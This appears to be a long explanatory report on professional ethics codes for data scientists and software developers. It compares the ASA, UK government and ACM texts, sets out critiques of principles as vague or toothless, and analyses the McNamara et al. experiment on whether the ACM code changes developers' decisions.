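Principle E covers working with people from other professions, who may have different ethical standards. Practitioners should discuss disagreements respectfully, but follow the ASA guidelines in their statistical work if the standards conflict. Principle F covers duties to fellow practitioners, such as fair peer review and making work reproducible. Under principle G, leaders should protect staff who comply with the guidelines. They should also build a culture in which people check whether models still work, including for different subgroups.

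Principle H concerns misconduct, and much of it protects the accused. Practitioners should establish the facts before making an allegation, take complaints discreetly to the relevant institutional body, and avoid publicly attacking anyone's reputation during an investigation. They should also discourage retaliation against people who raise concerns responsibly. This process works reasonably well in a university, but a data scientist at a small app company may have no one to complain to except the managers who approved the practice. Principle H also has no equivalent of ACM's provision for whistleblowing.

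The American Statistical Association's guidelines include no penalty for people who ignore them. However, the association tells practitioners to look to the guidelines for "guidance, not exceptions" when an unexpected problem arises, and considers it unprofessional to exploit gaps in them.

Tractenberg and Park (2023) call the guidelines "actionable - not aspirational" in a comparison with international guidance for statisticians. Tractenberg co-chaired the group that revised the guidelines, so this judgment is not independent. The description fits the item on multiple comparisons, since a colleague can check whether an analyst disclosed all 20. It is harder to defend for the item on considering the impact of one's work on society. The next revision of the guidelines is due in 2027.

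### The UK Data and AI Ethics Framework

The UK government wrote its Data and AI Ethics Framework for public servants, including those who buy systems from others. A private health app company has no duty to follow it, but may encounter it when selling to a public body, because the government tells officials to hold suppliers to the standards they would apply to their own work and to write responsibilities into the contract.

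The version of 18 December 2025 has seven principles. Under the first, transparency, teams should work out why they are being open, about what and to whom, then ask the intended audience what it would find useful. Under accountability, each project needs a named senior owner and each data set a named data owner, and people must have a way to contest decisions. Teams should avoid fully automating decisions that could significantly affect people, a safeguard missing from the ASA guidelines.

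Fairness requires teams to choose a measure that suits the project. This might be equal error rates between groups for a system that flags fraudulent claims, or proportional access for research grants. Teams should also look for proxies, data that indirectly reveal something else, as a postcode may suggest a person's race. On privacy, the UK Government's rule of thumb is that "nobody should be surprised about how their data is being used". Teams should treat any model trained on data about people as though it might contain personal data, since language models can memorise such data and leak them.

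Safety includes accurate data, security and reliable performance, and teams should not use a system if they cannot make it safe enough. Societal impact covers wider effects. For example, a call-centre chatbot may save money but leave callers feeling powerless. Environmental sustainability covers the energy, water and materials a project consumes. It is the principle least obviously connected to a mood diary, but collecting less data helps with both sustainability and privacy.

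The framework covers validity in sections on data quality and several kinds of bias. One kind, which affects the sleep app, arises when a measurement doesn't match what it is supposed to measure. The framework also recommends testing a service before and after launch. It gives no advice on multiple comparisons, though government statisticians have separate guidance.

### Trade-offs between the British principles

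The UK Government acknowledges that the principles can conflict. Its example is demographic information, which may help a team find bias but gives people less privacy. It suggests ways to reach a decision rather than ranking the principles. Teams can engage with the communities affected, consult legal and human rights frameworks, consider whether an action is proportionate and necessary, hold inclusive discussions, and monitor the outcome so that they can adjust. They should also document the trade-offs they make.

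The necessity test is probably the most useful of these, because it can sometimes remove the conflict. A team that wants to know whether its model works equally well for all ethnic groups may be able to find out from a few hundred volunteers, without recording every user's ethnicity. If it can't, the team has to decide how much privacy to give up for the check, and the framework contains no answer to that. The written record at least lets someone else question the decision later.

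### How the British framework changed

The first version was a 2016 beta called the Data Science Ethical Framework, according to the Government Digital Service's blog post *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017). The 2018 version had seven principles, different from the present seven. In 2020 officials reorganised the text into three principles (transparency, accountability and fairness) and five actions for the stages of a project: define the public benefit, involve diverse expertise, comply with the law, review the data's quality and limitations, and evaluate the wider effects.

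Teams using the 2020 version scored their projects from 0 to 5 on each principle and action. A project with no public information about its methods would get 0 for transparency. The 2025 framework has no scores, and teams record their reasoning in a separate self-assessment tool. Privacy is now a separate principle. The 2020 version covered it mainly under legal compliance and data quality, and mentioned the environment only briefly, under human rights.

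The UK Government has since dropped at least one good question that it asked teams in 2020, which was whether using data for a second purpose would make people less willing to provide the same data again for the original one. Health app developers could usefully ask this too, because a woman who learns that a company has sold her menstrual cycle dates may stop recording them or record false ones.

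Before the 2020 revision, officials surveyed people who worked with data across government, asking whether they had used the framework and, if not, why not. *Updating the Government Data Ethics Framework* (2020), a UK Government blog post, reports that the initial findings showed "little awareness" of it but gives no figures. The survey appears to have followed the 2018 revision, so people had had about two years or more to come across some version of the framework. Better wording can't improve the conduct of people who don't know the document exists. Officials also asked workshop participants about making the framework mandatory, but it has remained guidance. GDS's *Guidance for AI adoption* listed an interactive version for April 2026, intended to make the framework easier to use.

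### Other codes and oaths for data scientists

The Royal Statistical Society and Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *A Guide for Ethical Data Science* (2019) grew out of four workshops with practitioners. Its five themes are value to society, avoiding harm, professional competence, trustworthiness, and accountability and oversight. For each theme, a table lists general practices and ways to carry them out. The guide advises practitioners to consider the effect of deriving people's demographic details or linking their data with other data. It also advises them to consider simpler models and to disclose why a more accurate one performs better. The guide warns that newer sources such as social media have "limited capacity for informed consent".

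The guide is not binding, and both societies state that it imposes no new obligations on their members, who are bound by separate codes. The Royal Statistical Society's *Code of Conduct* (2025) applies to all its Fellows. Actuaries, who calculate financial risks for insurers and pension funds, must comply with the Actuaries' Code, which covers integrity, competence, impartiality, compliance, speaking up and communication. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Ethical and professional guidance on Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how that code applies to data work. Integrity, for example, could include making sure that people have given appropriate consent for the purpose their data will be used for. If an actuary and a data scientist who belongs to no professional body build the same model for a health insurer, only the actuary is accountable to such a body for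 it.

Data leaders from business, government, universities, journalism and charities also wrote and signed their own code, the *Manifesto for Data Practices*. data.world (2018), whose staff helped write it, announced it in March 2018. Signatories promise, among other things, to mitigate bias in themselves and their data, to invite fair criticism, and to protect the privacy and security of the people in their data. The promise on privacy is one sentence and doesn't cover consent or retention. The manifesto is only a promise, and it binds only the people who sign it.

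The National Academies' *Data Science for Undergraduates* (2018) proposed a Data Science Oath similar to the Hippocratic Oath for doctors, and described both oaths as necessary but not sufficient.

A more detailed code of conduct isn't necessarily better. *Some things I don't like about the Oxford-Munich Code of Conduct* (notstatschat, 2019) explains why a data science teacher left that fairly detailed draft code out of a course. One objection was that it included organisational rules that might be good practice or reasonable contract terms but were not ethical requirements.

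### The ACM, ASA and UK texts compared

The ACM has the firmest rule on secondary use, while the ASA is the most specific about validity. The three also differ on how people should resolve conflicts between principles.

| | ACM (2018) | ASA (2022) | UK framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Collect the minimum personal information the system needs | Neither collect nor use more data than necessary | Justify each item; consider anonymised or synthetic data |
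| Consent | Obtain informed consent | Stay within consent where it applies; otherwise consider people's interests and welfare | If relying on consent, make it informed, free, specific, unambiguous and easy to withdraw |
| Secondary use | Get consent for a new purpose | Apply the same rule as for the first use, including to linking and sharing | Keep to the intended purpose |
| Validity | Evaluate systems thoroughly; disclose limitations | Use valid methods; disclose assumptions, unplanned analyses and multiple comparisons | Check data for quality and bias; test before and after launch |
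| Conflict between principles | Treat the public good as paramount | Put scientific integrity and the guidelines first | Consult those affected, weigh necessity and proportionality, and record the decision |

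## Why general principles leave decisions open

Nearly all codes and guidelines for software and data work favour privacy, honesty and avoiding harm. They differ most over what people should do when these aims conflict. Critics suspect that agreement on the aims means little, because a principle everyone can accept may be too general to settle any decision.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) argues that the values in codes of ethics are underdetermined, meaning that they are compatible with several conflicting decisions. For instance, "respect privacy" is compatible with storing a user's sleep records on her phone, storing them encrypted on a company's server, or never storing them at all.

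Gogoll and colleagues accept the values in codes of ethics but argue that they leave specific decisions open. Nobody can reasonably dispute that software should respect human dignity, but this principle doesn't determine how long a database should keep a record. They attribute the problem to the nature of values rather than careless drafting, because a value meant to apply in every context can't contain the details of any particular one. They mention an experiment in which the ACM code had no observed effect on developers' decisions, but their argument is conceptual and doesn't depend on it.

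### Agreement among 84 guidelines

Ethics codes share core values but differ in the details. The best-known evidence comes from AI guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

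Jobin and colleagues found less agreement when they examined what the documents meant. For transparency, some issuers wanted companies to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or just their use of AI. The documents often left privacy undefined. The intended beneficiaries of AI ranged from customers to "everyone" or "all sentient creatures". Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, larger and more varied data sets may reduce bias, but people who control their own data may decline to share it.

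The count of shared principles probably overstates the agreement among the documents, because it depends on how the researchers grouped words. They filed "security", "precaution" and "prevention" under non-maleficence, and "diversity", "remedy" and "access" under justice. Two documents could therefore both count as supporting justice even if one asked for a more diverse workforce and the other for a right of appeal.

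The figure of 84 is from 2019. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a figure of over 600 for the wider category of AI policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports. Organisations still interpreted and applied the shared principles in very different ways.

### A navigation app with two designs

People who agree on what each value means may still have to choose between values. Gogoll and colleagues use the example of an app that tracks its users' location. Many people might accept an anti-doping authority tracking professional athletes, but they would be appalled if a navigation app monitored ordinary drivers in the same way.

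For example, suppose a team has two designs for a navigation app and scores each from 0 to 1 on privacy and on usefulness. Design A deletes the data from each trip as soon as the trip ends, so it can't learn a driver's habits or predict traffic very well. It scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.4 on usefulness. Design B stores the data from every trip on the company's server and makes much better predictions. It scores 0.5 on privacy and 0.8 on usefulness.

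Let *w* be the share of the total weight that the team gives to privacy, so that usefulness gets 1 − *w*. The overall scores are:

- Design A: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
- Design B: 0.5*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

A scores higher than B when 0.8*w* > 0.4, or *w* > 0.5. A team that gives privacy 60% of the weight gets 0.70 for A and 0.62 for B, so it should build A. A team that gives privacy 40% gets 0.60 for A and 0.68 for B, so it should build B. Both teams respect privacy and want to help their users, and because no code states the weight, both can claim to follow the same code.

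The main computing codes put the public first, but that doesn't help much here because privacy and usefulness are both good for the public. It would help if the only argument for B were that the company could sell the trip data.

The scores are also open to dispute. If someone persuades the team that A deserves only 0.8 for privacy, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, and a team that gives privacy 55% of the weight will switch to B. A person who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting a score without mentioning the weights. Adding the scores is also a choice, and some people would object to it because they think no amount of convenience makes up for a record of every clinic visit.

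Principles do settle some choices. A team that values both privacy and usefulness has no reason to build a design C that scores 0.5 on privacy and 0.4 on usefulness, because B is just as private and more useful, and A is just as useful and more private. Economists say that A and B are on the efficiency frontier, meaning that no available design is better than either of them in one respect without being worse in the other. Gogoll and colleagues think ethical codes help little in easy cases, such as rejecting C, and hardly at all in choosing between designs on the frontier.

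The first half of that judgment seems too harsh. Teams in a hurry do build things like C because nobody looked for anything better, and a code of ethics could prompt someone to look. It might even lead the team to a new design. For example, an app that stored trips only on the user's phone might score 0.85 on privacy and 0.75 on usefulness. It would then beat both A and B overall, unless the team gave privacy less than 12.5% or more than 87.5% of the weight.

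The second half is more convincing. The right weight presumably differs between the athletes and the drivers, so a code for all computing professionals couldn't state one number without being wrong for somebody. But a clause can set a limit instead of a weight. A rule requiring a privacy score of at least 0.6 would exclude design B, however useful it was. ACM's requirement of consent before any new use of personal data is a limit of this kind. A company that wants to sell its drivers' trip data can't make up for missing consent with better traffic predictions. Someone still has to justify where the limit is set, but developers who accept it no longer need to agree on the weights.

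### How people fill the gap

Gogoll and colleagues expect underdetermination to encourage four bad habits, one of which is cherry-picking. A team with a dozen values can nearly always find one that supports the option it already prefers, or the cheapest option. The navigation team could defend A by citing privacy, or B by citing the social benefit of better traffic data.

General principles can also make developers indifferent. Codes contain many statements that nobody would dispute, and a developer who reads a page of them may conclude that she will end up deciding by instinct and deadline pressure anyway.

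Values also set goals without giving the steps to reach them, which makes them hard to use during design. Gogoll and colleagues therefore expect teams to consider ethics only at the end and pick whichever values fit the finished product, which they call "ex-post orientation". Finally, people want a quick rule of thumb so they can rely on gut feeling. Such rules may work in familiar situations, but there is little reason to trust them with a new kind of software.

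The codes partly address this problem. The IEEE Computer Society publishes the 1999 code with a warning against using parts of it in isolation to justify errors. According to the text in Communications of the ACM, when standards conflict, engineers should act in the way most consistent with the spirit of the code. ACM also wants people to consider its principles as a whole, because considering only one often leads to an incomplete answer. A developer who cites the benefit to society but never mentions privacy is therefore misusing the code, and a colleague can point this out. But even when developers consider both values, reading the code as a whole doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

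Defenders of the codes can also say that the codes were never presented as algorithms for making ethical decisions. Gogoll and colleagues quote ACM's own statement to this effect, but they treat it as an admission of a weakness. They ask how a code can be the basis for an ethical decision if the engineer has to do all the reasoning. A list of considerations can still help an engineer who would otherwise have forgotten one of them, even if she has to weigh them herself.

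Their quotation from the ACM code also stops just before the words that make the public good the paramount consideration. They go on to argue that codes offer an array of values without ranking them, but the ACM code does rank the public good above the rest. This rules out the crudest kind of cherry-picking, in which a developer cites loyalty to an employer as a reason to harm users, though it would not have helped the navigation team.

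The four habits are predictions about behaviour, and the evidence for them is indirect. Gogoll and colleagues cite general research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to believe, and on people's preference for the easiest option. They did not observe teams using codes. Developers without a code can rationalise too, so a vague code may still be better than none. Gogoll and colleagues recommend regular ethical deliberation within the team, and they still give codes a modest role in it, which is to help developers see which values might be relevant.

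### Decisions made before a developer starts

A principle may also seem empty because the reader has very little left to decide. Gogoll and colleagues distinguish four levels of decision and illustrate them with a robot that looks after old people. The last column of the table below applies the same levels to a sleep tracker.

| Level | Who decides | Nursing robot | Sleep tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
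| Politics | Society | Should robots care for old people? | May companies sell data about sleep? |
| Business strategy | The company | Should the company build one, and how will it make money? | Will the money come from subscriptions or advertising? |
| Product concept | The project team | What should the robot be able to do? | Should the app record sound as well as movement? |
| Development | The development team | How should the team build each feature within these limits? | Where does the app store the recordings, and for how long? |

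By the time a developer starts work, lawmakers have permitted the product, managers have chosen the business model, and a project team has written the requirements. The decisions left to the developer can still matter a lot. For example, a robot that helps people who have fallen needs a camera, but its developers can blur the images, prevent it from recording a person undressing, or design it to store no images.

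The levels overlap in practice. Gogoll and colleagues mention how Google handled people's requests to remove information about them from search results under the European "right to be forgotten". In at least some cases, an engineer who flagged a request as a bug in effect made the decision, because the legal team did no final review. Companies can't pass every ethical question up to specialists, who are expensive and busy, and some questions end up with the engineer anyway.

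Codes are criticized as too general partly because a general code has to cover all four levels. A developer who only needs to decide where to store some recordings will find much of it irrelevant. Writing a separate document for each level might solve this problem, but more precise wording wouldn't.

But the scheme could also give developers too little responsibility. Gogoll and colleagues want developers to deal only with issues that they can affect and that fall within their expertise, although developers who notice that managers have overlooked a serious problem have a duty to raise it. The computing codes set a stricter standard. Under the 1999 code, an engineer should approve software only with a well-founded belief that it will not reduce people's privacy. A developer who knows that the sleep tracker sends recordings to advertisers can't meet that condition, even if management chose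 the business model.

### How medicine made broad principles specific

Medical ethics also has very general principles, and people have been using them for decades. Beauchamp and Childress never expected anyone to read a decision straight off "respect autonomy". Their principles need balancing against one another, and they need specification, which means narrowing a principle by stating who must do what, when and to whom. The same method works for a sleep app:

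1. Respect privacy.
2. Keep personal data no longer than the purpose needs.
3. The developers delete each night's movement recording within 30 days of estimating the user's sleep, unless she has chosen to keep it.

Each version allows fewer decisions than the one before, and a tester can check whether the developers have complied with the last version. If a principle can always be made more specific, the general version is only a starting point.

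Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, accepts that medicine has successfully turned broad principles into practical guidance. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, covered only professional conduct and gave doctors a paternalistic duty to do good and minimise harm. The current code is highly detailed and covers a wide range of practices and technologies. Disasters drove some of the changes in medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors today seldom cite the broad principles when making decisions. They rely on their hospital's policies and on earlier cases, which already take the principles into account.

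Mittelstadt gives four reasons for doubting that AI developers can do the same. He treats software engineering as the closest comparison to AI development, and most of what he describes also applies to software in general.

Mittelstadt's first reason is that medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, whereas companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Disagreements about ethics in medicine are therefore at least partly cooperative, since everyone is supposed to want the same thing for the patient, but in a software company they can become contests between the users' interests and the firm's. Hospitals and drug companies need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to get it. This reason seems especially strong for health apps.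 The user of a depression app is in a position similar to a patient's, but the app's maker may earn more by selling what she writes than by helping her.

Medicine also has a long professional history, which doctors have used to work out what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of good practice. They may also learn less from their mistakes, because someone who sets a threshold in a model may never meet the people it affects, whereas a surgeon often sees the harm from a bad decision. Mittelstadt adds that large teams build these systems, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one person. Developers can build up a professional history over time, though, and computing societies have been revising their codes since the 1960s.

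The remaining reasons are institutional. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and other established ways of turning principles into everyday practice. Technology designers have methods for this too, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, and companies may drop them when they cost money. Doctors also face malpractice suits and can lose their licences, which gives them a reason to follow detailed rules.

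Mittelstadt also argues, perhaps most importantly, that agreement on a principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it. Everyone may support privacy, but this does not show that a sleep app should delete recordings after 30 days rather than 7 or 300. Each more specific rule needs its own justification. He also calls concepts such as fairness "essentially contested", meaning that reasonable people disagree about what they require. Two teams could therefore specify the same principle carefully and in good faith and still end up with incompatible rules.

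These obstacles are serious, but they don't rule out specification outside medicine. Software has no institution with the authority to do it for the whole field, but a professional society can do some of it for its own members. In April 2026, AAPOR (2026), the American association for people who conduct opinion surveys, proposed changes to its code that included new requirements on disclosure and responsibility, partly because of AI. It also planned to stop reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle. Like software developers, survey researchers generally don't need a licence, so licensing doesn't seem necessary for writing more detailed rules, though it may be necessary for making everyone follow them.

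### Vagueness, conflict and lack of force

Some clauses in the computing codes are already specific. ACM's principle on privacy, for example, has fairly definite requirements on collecting, keeping and reusing personal information. Mittelstadt describes the ACM and IEEE codes as short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms of behaviour, which fits much of their content but not the privacy principle.

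These three requirements were already in the 1992 code, whose text appears in ACM's *General Moral Imperatives*. A company that sells its users' cycle dates without asking breaks a rule that computing professionals have had for more than thirty years, and the wording of the rule did not cause the violation.

Critics who call principles "too high-level" often conflate three complaints. Each has its own remedy, which may not address the others.

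| Complaint | What goes wrong | Example from a health app | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | People can't tell what the principle requires | "Collect the minimum": does a sleep tracker need the user's age? | Specification |
| Conflict | People can't meet two requirements at once | Checking a model for racial bias may need data on race that the team would otherwise not collect | A ranking, a limit or a procedure for deciding |
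| Lack of force | People know what the principle requires and ignore it | A company sells cycle dates without consent | Audits, penalties or different incentives |

Even a vague rule can have force, unlike the precise rule on reuse. Laws in many countries require people to take "reasonable care", which is at least as vague as anything in a code of ethics, but courts interpret the phrase and order people to pay damages when they fall short of it. Over time, their decisions show everyone else what it means. Vagueness does the most damage when the company that has to follow a principle is also the only one interpreting it.

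Making principles more precise can bring them into conflict. While "be fair" and "respect privacy" are vague, a team can believe that it follows both. Once fairness means testing the model on every ethnic group, and privacy means not recording anyone's ethnicity, the team has to choose. The choice is uncomfortable, but the added precision is usually an improvement because the team now knows what it is choosing between.

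### The charge that tech ethics is toothless

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, calls the principles of tech ethics "abstract and toothless". By "tech ethics" he means the codes, company principles, advisory boards and courses that spread after scandals in the late 2010s, such as Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of data from millions of Facebook users. He argues that general statements hide the disagreements that made people want tech ethics, and that their abstraction is especially troubling because nobody can enforce the principles.

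One of Green's examples shows how hard it can be to separate these faults in practice. Microsoft had published principles for AI and promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk. It then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company that, according to Green, supports military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. The promise was fairly specific, but it covered deploying the technology and did not mention investing in a company that deploys it. More careful wording could have closed that gap, but Microsoft could still have interpreted or withdrawn its own promise.

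Sometimes principles are vague because the people they might have constrained helped to write them. Green recounts what happened to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger's task was to develop "red lines" that uses of AI should not cross. Industry representatives removed them from the final guidelines, which Metzinger later described as "deliberately vague". This is only one participant's account, but if it is accurate, better drafting would not have fixed the vagueness, because the drafters rejected a clearer version.

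Green calls the wider pattern "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and avoid regulation. He also objects that tech ethics focuses on individual engineers, who have little power over corporate strategy. Engineers who protest against a project often resign or lose their place on it, while the company carries on. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) makes a similar objection more fiercely and wants ethics to stop "fetishising" the individual moral agent. Both believe that the worst harms come from decisions at the levels of politics and business strategy, where codes for developers have the least influence.

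That objection is weaker against the professional codes than against most company principles. The ACM code has a part for leaders, and the 1999 code has 12 clauses for managers. However, both apply to a manager as a professional. Neither gives a professional society authority over the company, which is not a member and can replace a manager who objects to its business model.

Green considers careful moral reasoning essential, but he distinguishes it from ethics as companies practise it. He warns that people who defend moral reasoning can end up making the corporate version look respectable.

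### The charge that AI principles are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and argues that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because their key terms can cover almost anything. His best example is sustainability, since even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Munn thinks companies can define the words in any code to suit a product they have already planned, so they don't need to shop around among codes for the easiest principles, as other critics have worried they will.

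He calls the principles "isolated" because they sit in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics. A developer who never studied ethics, in a company where nobody discusses it, is unlikely to notice when a principle applies. This problem is different from vagueness, conflict and lack of force, because the developer may have no wish to evade the principle and may find it clear once somebody mentions it. The British officials who found "little awareness" of their own framework met the same problem in government.

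Privacy has clear cases even though people disagree about its boundaries, so Munn's argument about meaning proves less than he wants it to. On any ordinary understanding, a company violates a user's privacy if it tells advertisers about her miscarriage without her permission. A principle with unclear boundaries can still forbid the worst conduct, which does a lot of the harm with health data.

He is more persuasive about the difficulty of putting principles into software. He borrows a distinction between tension among principles, when a design must meet competing demands, and tension within a single principle, when a team tries to implement it technically. A team that reports having "implemented privacy" may have solved only the part of the problem that engineers know how to solve. Encrypting users' mood diaries, for example, satisfies one understanding of privacy by keeping outsiders from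 reading them, but it does nothing for a user who objects to the company itself reading them.

Munn also considers the principles dangerous because writing them takes money and expertise away from better work. He asserts this without measuring it. It would be true if the people who write principles would otherwise be auditing systems, but many of them are lawyers, officials or public relations staff who probably would not be.

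He wants developers to go beyond principles by paying attention to systems of oppression and working with the groups that AI harms most but that seldom have a say in it. He also recommends two narrower measures, audits and short standard documents. These documents include "datasheets", which record where a data set came from, how people collected it and what its limitations are, and "model cards", which report how well a model performs for different groups.

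The narrower proposals are good, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that principles are useless. A datasheet applies transparency, the most common principle in the 84 guidelines, by having a particular person write down particular facts. Someone with no general reason to value openness would have no reason to fill one in. Munn's criticism therefore applies more to organisations that publish a principle and do nothing further than to the principle itself.

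A datasheet is also no more binding than the principle behind it, unless a law, a customer or an employer demands one. O'Hara (2026) writes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that "there is no legal demand to be ethical". A health app company can still decide to ignore an ethical rule that is specific, conflicts with no other rule and is well known to every developer on the team.

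## Whether codes change what developers do

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether developers make better decisions when shown a code of ethics, and detected no effect. Critics of codes have cited the experiment ever since, but nobody appears to have repeated it with a larger group, so their case depends heavily on the answers of 168 people.

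### The experiment with the ACM code

The researchers began with pilot interviews in which they asked people about their own ethical decisions, but concluded that participants might not remember such decisions or might not want to discuss them face to face. They then sorted 82 posts about ethics from Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for developers, into six groups: reporting problems, collecting user data, intellectual property, code quality, honesty to customers, and managing staff and time. They used these posts to write vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation followed by a choice.

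The researchers were adapting the design of an older study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, and they added vignettes from it. They tested all 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and kept 11. They generally preferred vignettes that the students disagreed about, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice.

The participants were 63 undergraduates, who got extra credit in a software engineering course, and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, whom a survey company recruited. Each of them read that they had just joined a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups:

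- The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.
- The code group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM code. They saw a short version of it and could open the full text in another tab. The students saw a draft because ACM had not yet finished the 2018 version.

Everyone then read the vignettes in random order and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure". In one of McNamara and colleagues' vignettes, a developer can't meet an approaching deadline in normal working hours, and employees may not take the computer out of the office. The developer can download the data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay at work longer. Only one of the 63 students chose the hard drive.

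For each vignette, the researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. They set the significance threshold at 5% and, because they ran 11 tests, tightened it with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the proportion of false positives among the significant results.

McNamara and colleagues found no significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. They repeated the analysis with only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. This removed two people from the code group and did not change the findings.

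### The vignette on collecting user data

The vignette most relevant to health apps is about collecting user data. Of the people who saw the code, 29% (23 of 78) chose option A, compared with 41% (37 of 90) of the control group. The article gives the wording of the two options only in a supplementary file, so these counts alone don't show whether the people who saw the code were more or less protective of users' data.

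The gap is 11.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.3 points. A rough 95% interval runs from 26 points fewer people choosing A to 3 points more. The results are compatible with a code that has no effect on this decision and with one that changes the answer of one developer in four, so the experiment doesn't show that codes have no effect.

The researchers analysed students and professionals separately, which made small effects even harder to find. For an 80% chance of a significant result on this vignette, the code would have had to lower the share choosing A by roughly 25 percentage points among the professionals or 30 among the students, and by more after the correction. A text read in a couple of minutes rarely has an effect that large. A much smaller effect would still be worth having because showing people a code costs almost nothing, but detecting a shift of 5 points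 would take about 1,500 people in each group.

The next table combines students and professionals for the eight vignettes whose topics the article names.

| Vignette | Chose A, code group | Chose A, control group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting user data | 23 of 78 | 37 of 90 | 12 fewer |
| Responsibility to report | 58 of 78 | 56 of 90 | 12 more |
| Intellectual property | 48 of 78 | 44 of 90 | 13 more |
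| Code quality | 51 of 78 | 53 of 90 | 6 more |
| Honesty to customers | 37 of 78 | 40 of 90 | 3 more |
| Managing staff and time | 16 of 78 | 19 of 90 | 1 fewer |
| Data on a personal hard drive | 5 of 78 | 7 of 90 | 1 fewer |
| Software that cheats a test | 26 of 78 | 28 of 90 | 2 more |

The other three vignettes, all from the business study, had gaps of 11, 6 and 3 points. Four of the 11 vignettes therefore had gaps of at least 11 points, whereas chance alone would produce about one. This is a hint at most, because any cut-off picked after seeing the results is suspect, and for most vignettes the article doesn't state which option is more ethical.

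The design also made it hard to detect an effect of the code. The control group had read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to such a statement, which may be less than its effect on people told nothing about ethics. The researchers also favoured dilemmas on which people disagree, where Gogoll and colleagues expect a code to help least. Only 39 of the professionals and 24 of the students said they already knew that ACM had a code, so for most participants the experiment tested a first encounter lasting a few minutes rather than years of working under the code.

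In another respect, the study's conditions made the code easier to follow than it would be at work. The fictional company had made the code central to its culture, which is more support than most real employers give it. The participants also had no manager, deadline or salary to worry about, and were only reporting what they would do. If a code has little influence on people who risk nothing by following it, it may well have less influence when following it could hurt their careers or delay their work.

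Other accounts of the experiment are often more definite than its data. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), overstates the result, but the release accurately quotes Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, as saying only that they "were unable to find any effect". Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a short review with the same title as the paper, reports that the code had no observable effect and asks what could produce ethical decisions if a code does not. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also uses the result to argue that ethical guidelines do little.

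The experiment is fairly strong evidence against the idea that giving developers a code will transform their decisions, but its sample was too small to show much about whether a code improves them slightly. ACM presents its code as a basis for ethical decision-making, and a wide interval around zero is no evidence that it works as one.

### Developers who remembered the Volkswagen scandal

In one vignette, participants decided whether to create software that evades a test, a situation similar to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to detect an official inspection and pollute less during it. On the road, they emitted more than regulators allowed, and McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that this excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

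After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories in it. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had been willing. The difference was statistically significant (p = .013). The researchers suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone showed them how their decisions resemble notorious ones.

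This idea is promising, but nobody randomly assigned students to know about the scandal. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, such as caring more about pollution or about companies that break the law. The question also came after students had decided whether to write the software, so those who had just refused had a reason to think about cheating companies and could more easily recall one. Anandayuvaraj adds that the sample for this finding was very small.

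Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, although it had been international news about two years earlier and most of them were over 40. Many more must have heard of it, so the question seems to have measured who mentioned the scandal rather than who knew about it. The counts also imply that 42 of the professionals (40%) would have written the software, compared with 19% of the students. Perhaps experience makes people more used to doing what employers ask, but the two groups also differed in age, recruitment and payment.

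A proper test would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about a scandal before they decide. For developers of health apps, the story could be about a company that sold its users' menstrual cycle dates and what happened to the company afterwards. The experiment would also have to check whether the story affects decisions that resemble it less, because a developer who has learned not to cheat an emissions test may not see the similarity to collecting data an app doesn't need.

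### Codes in business ethics

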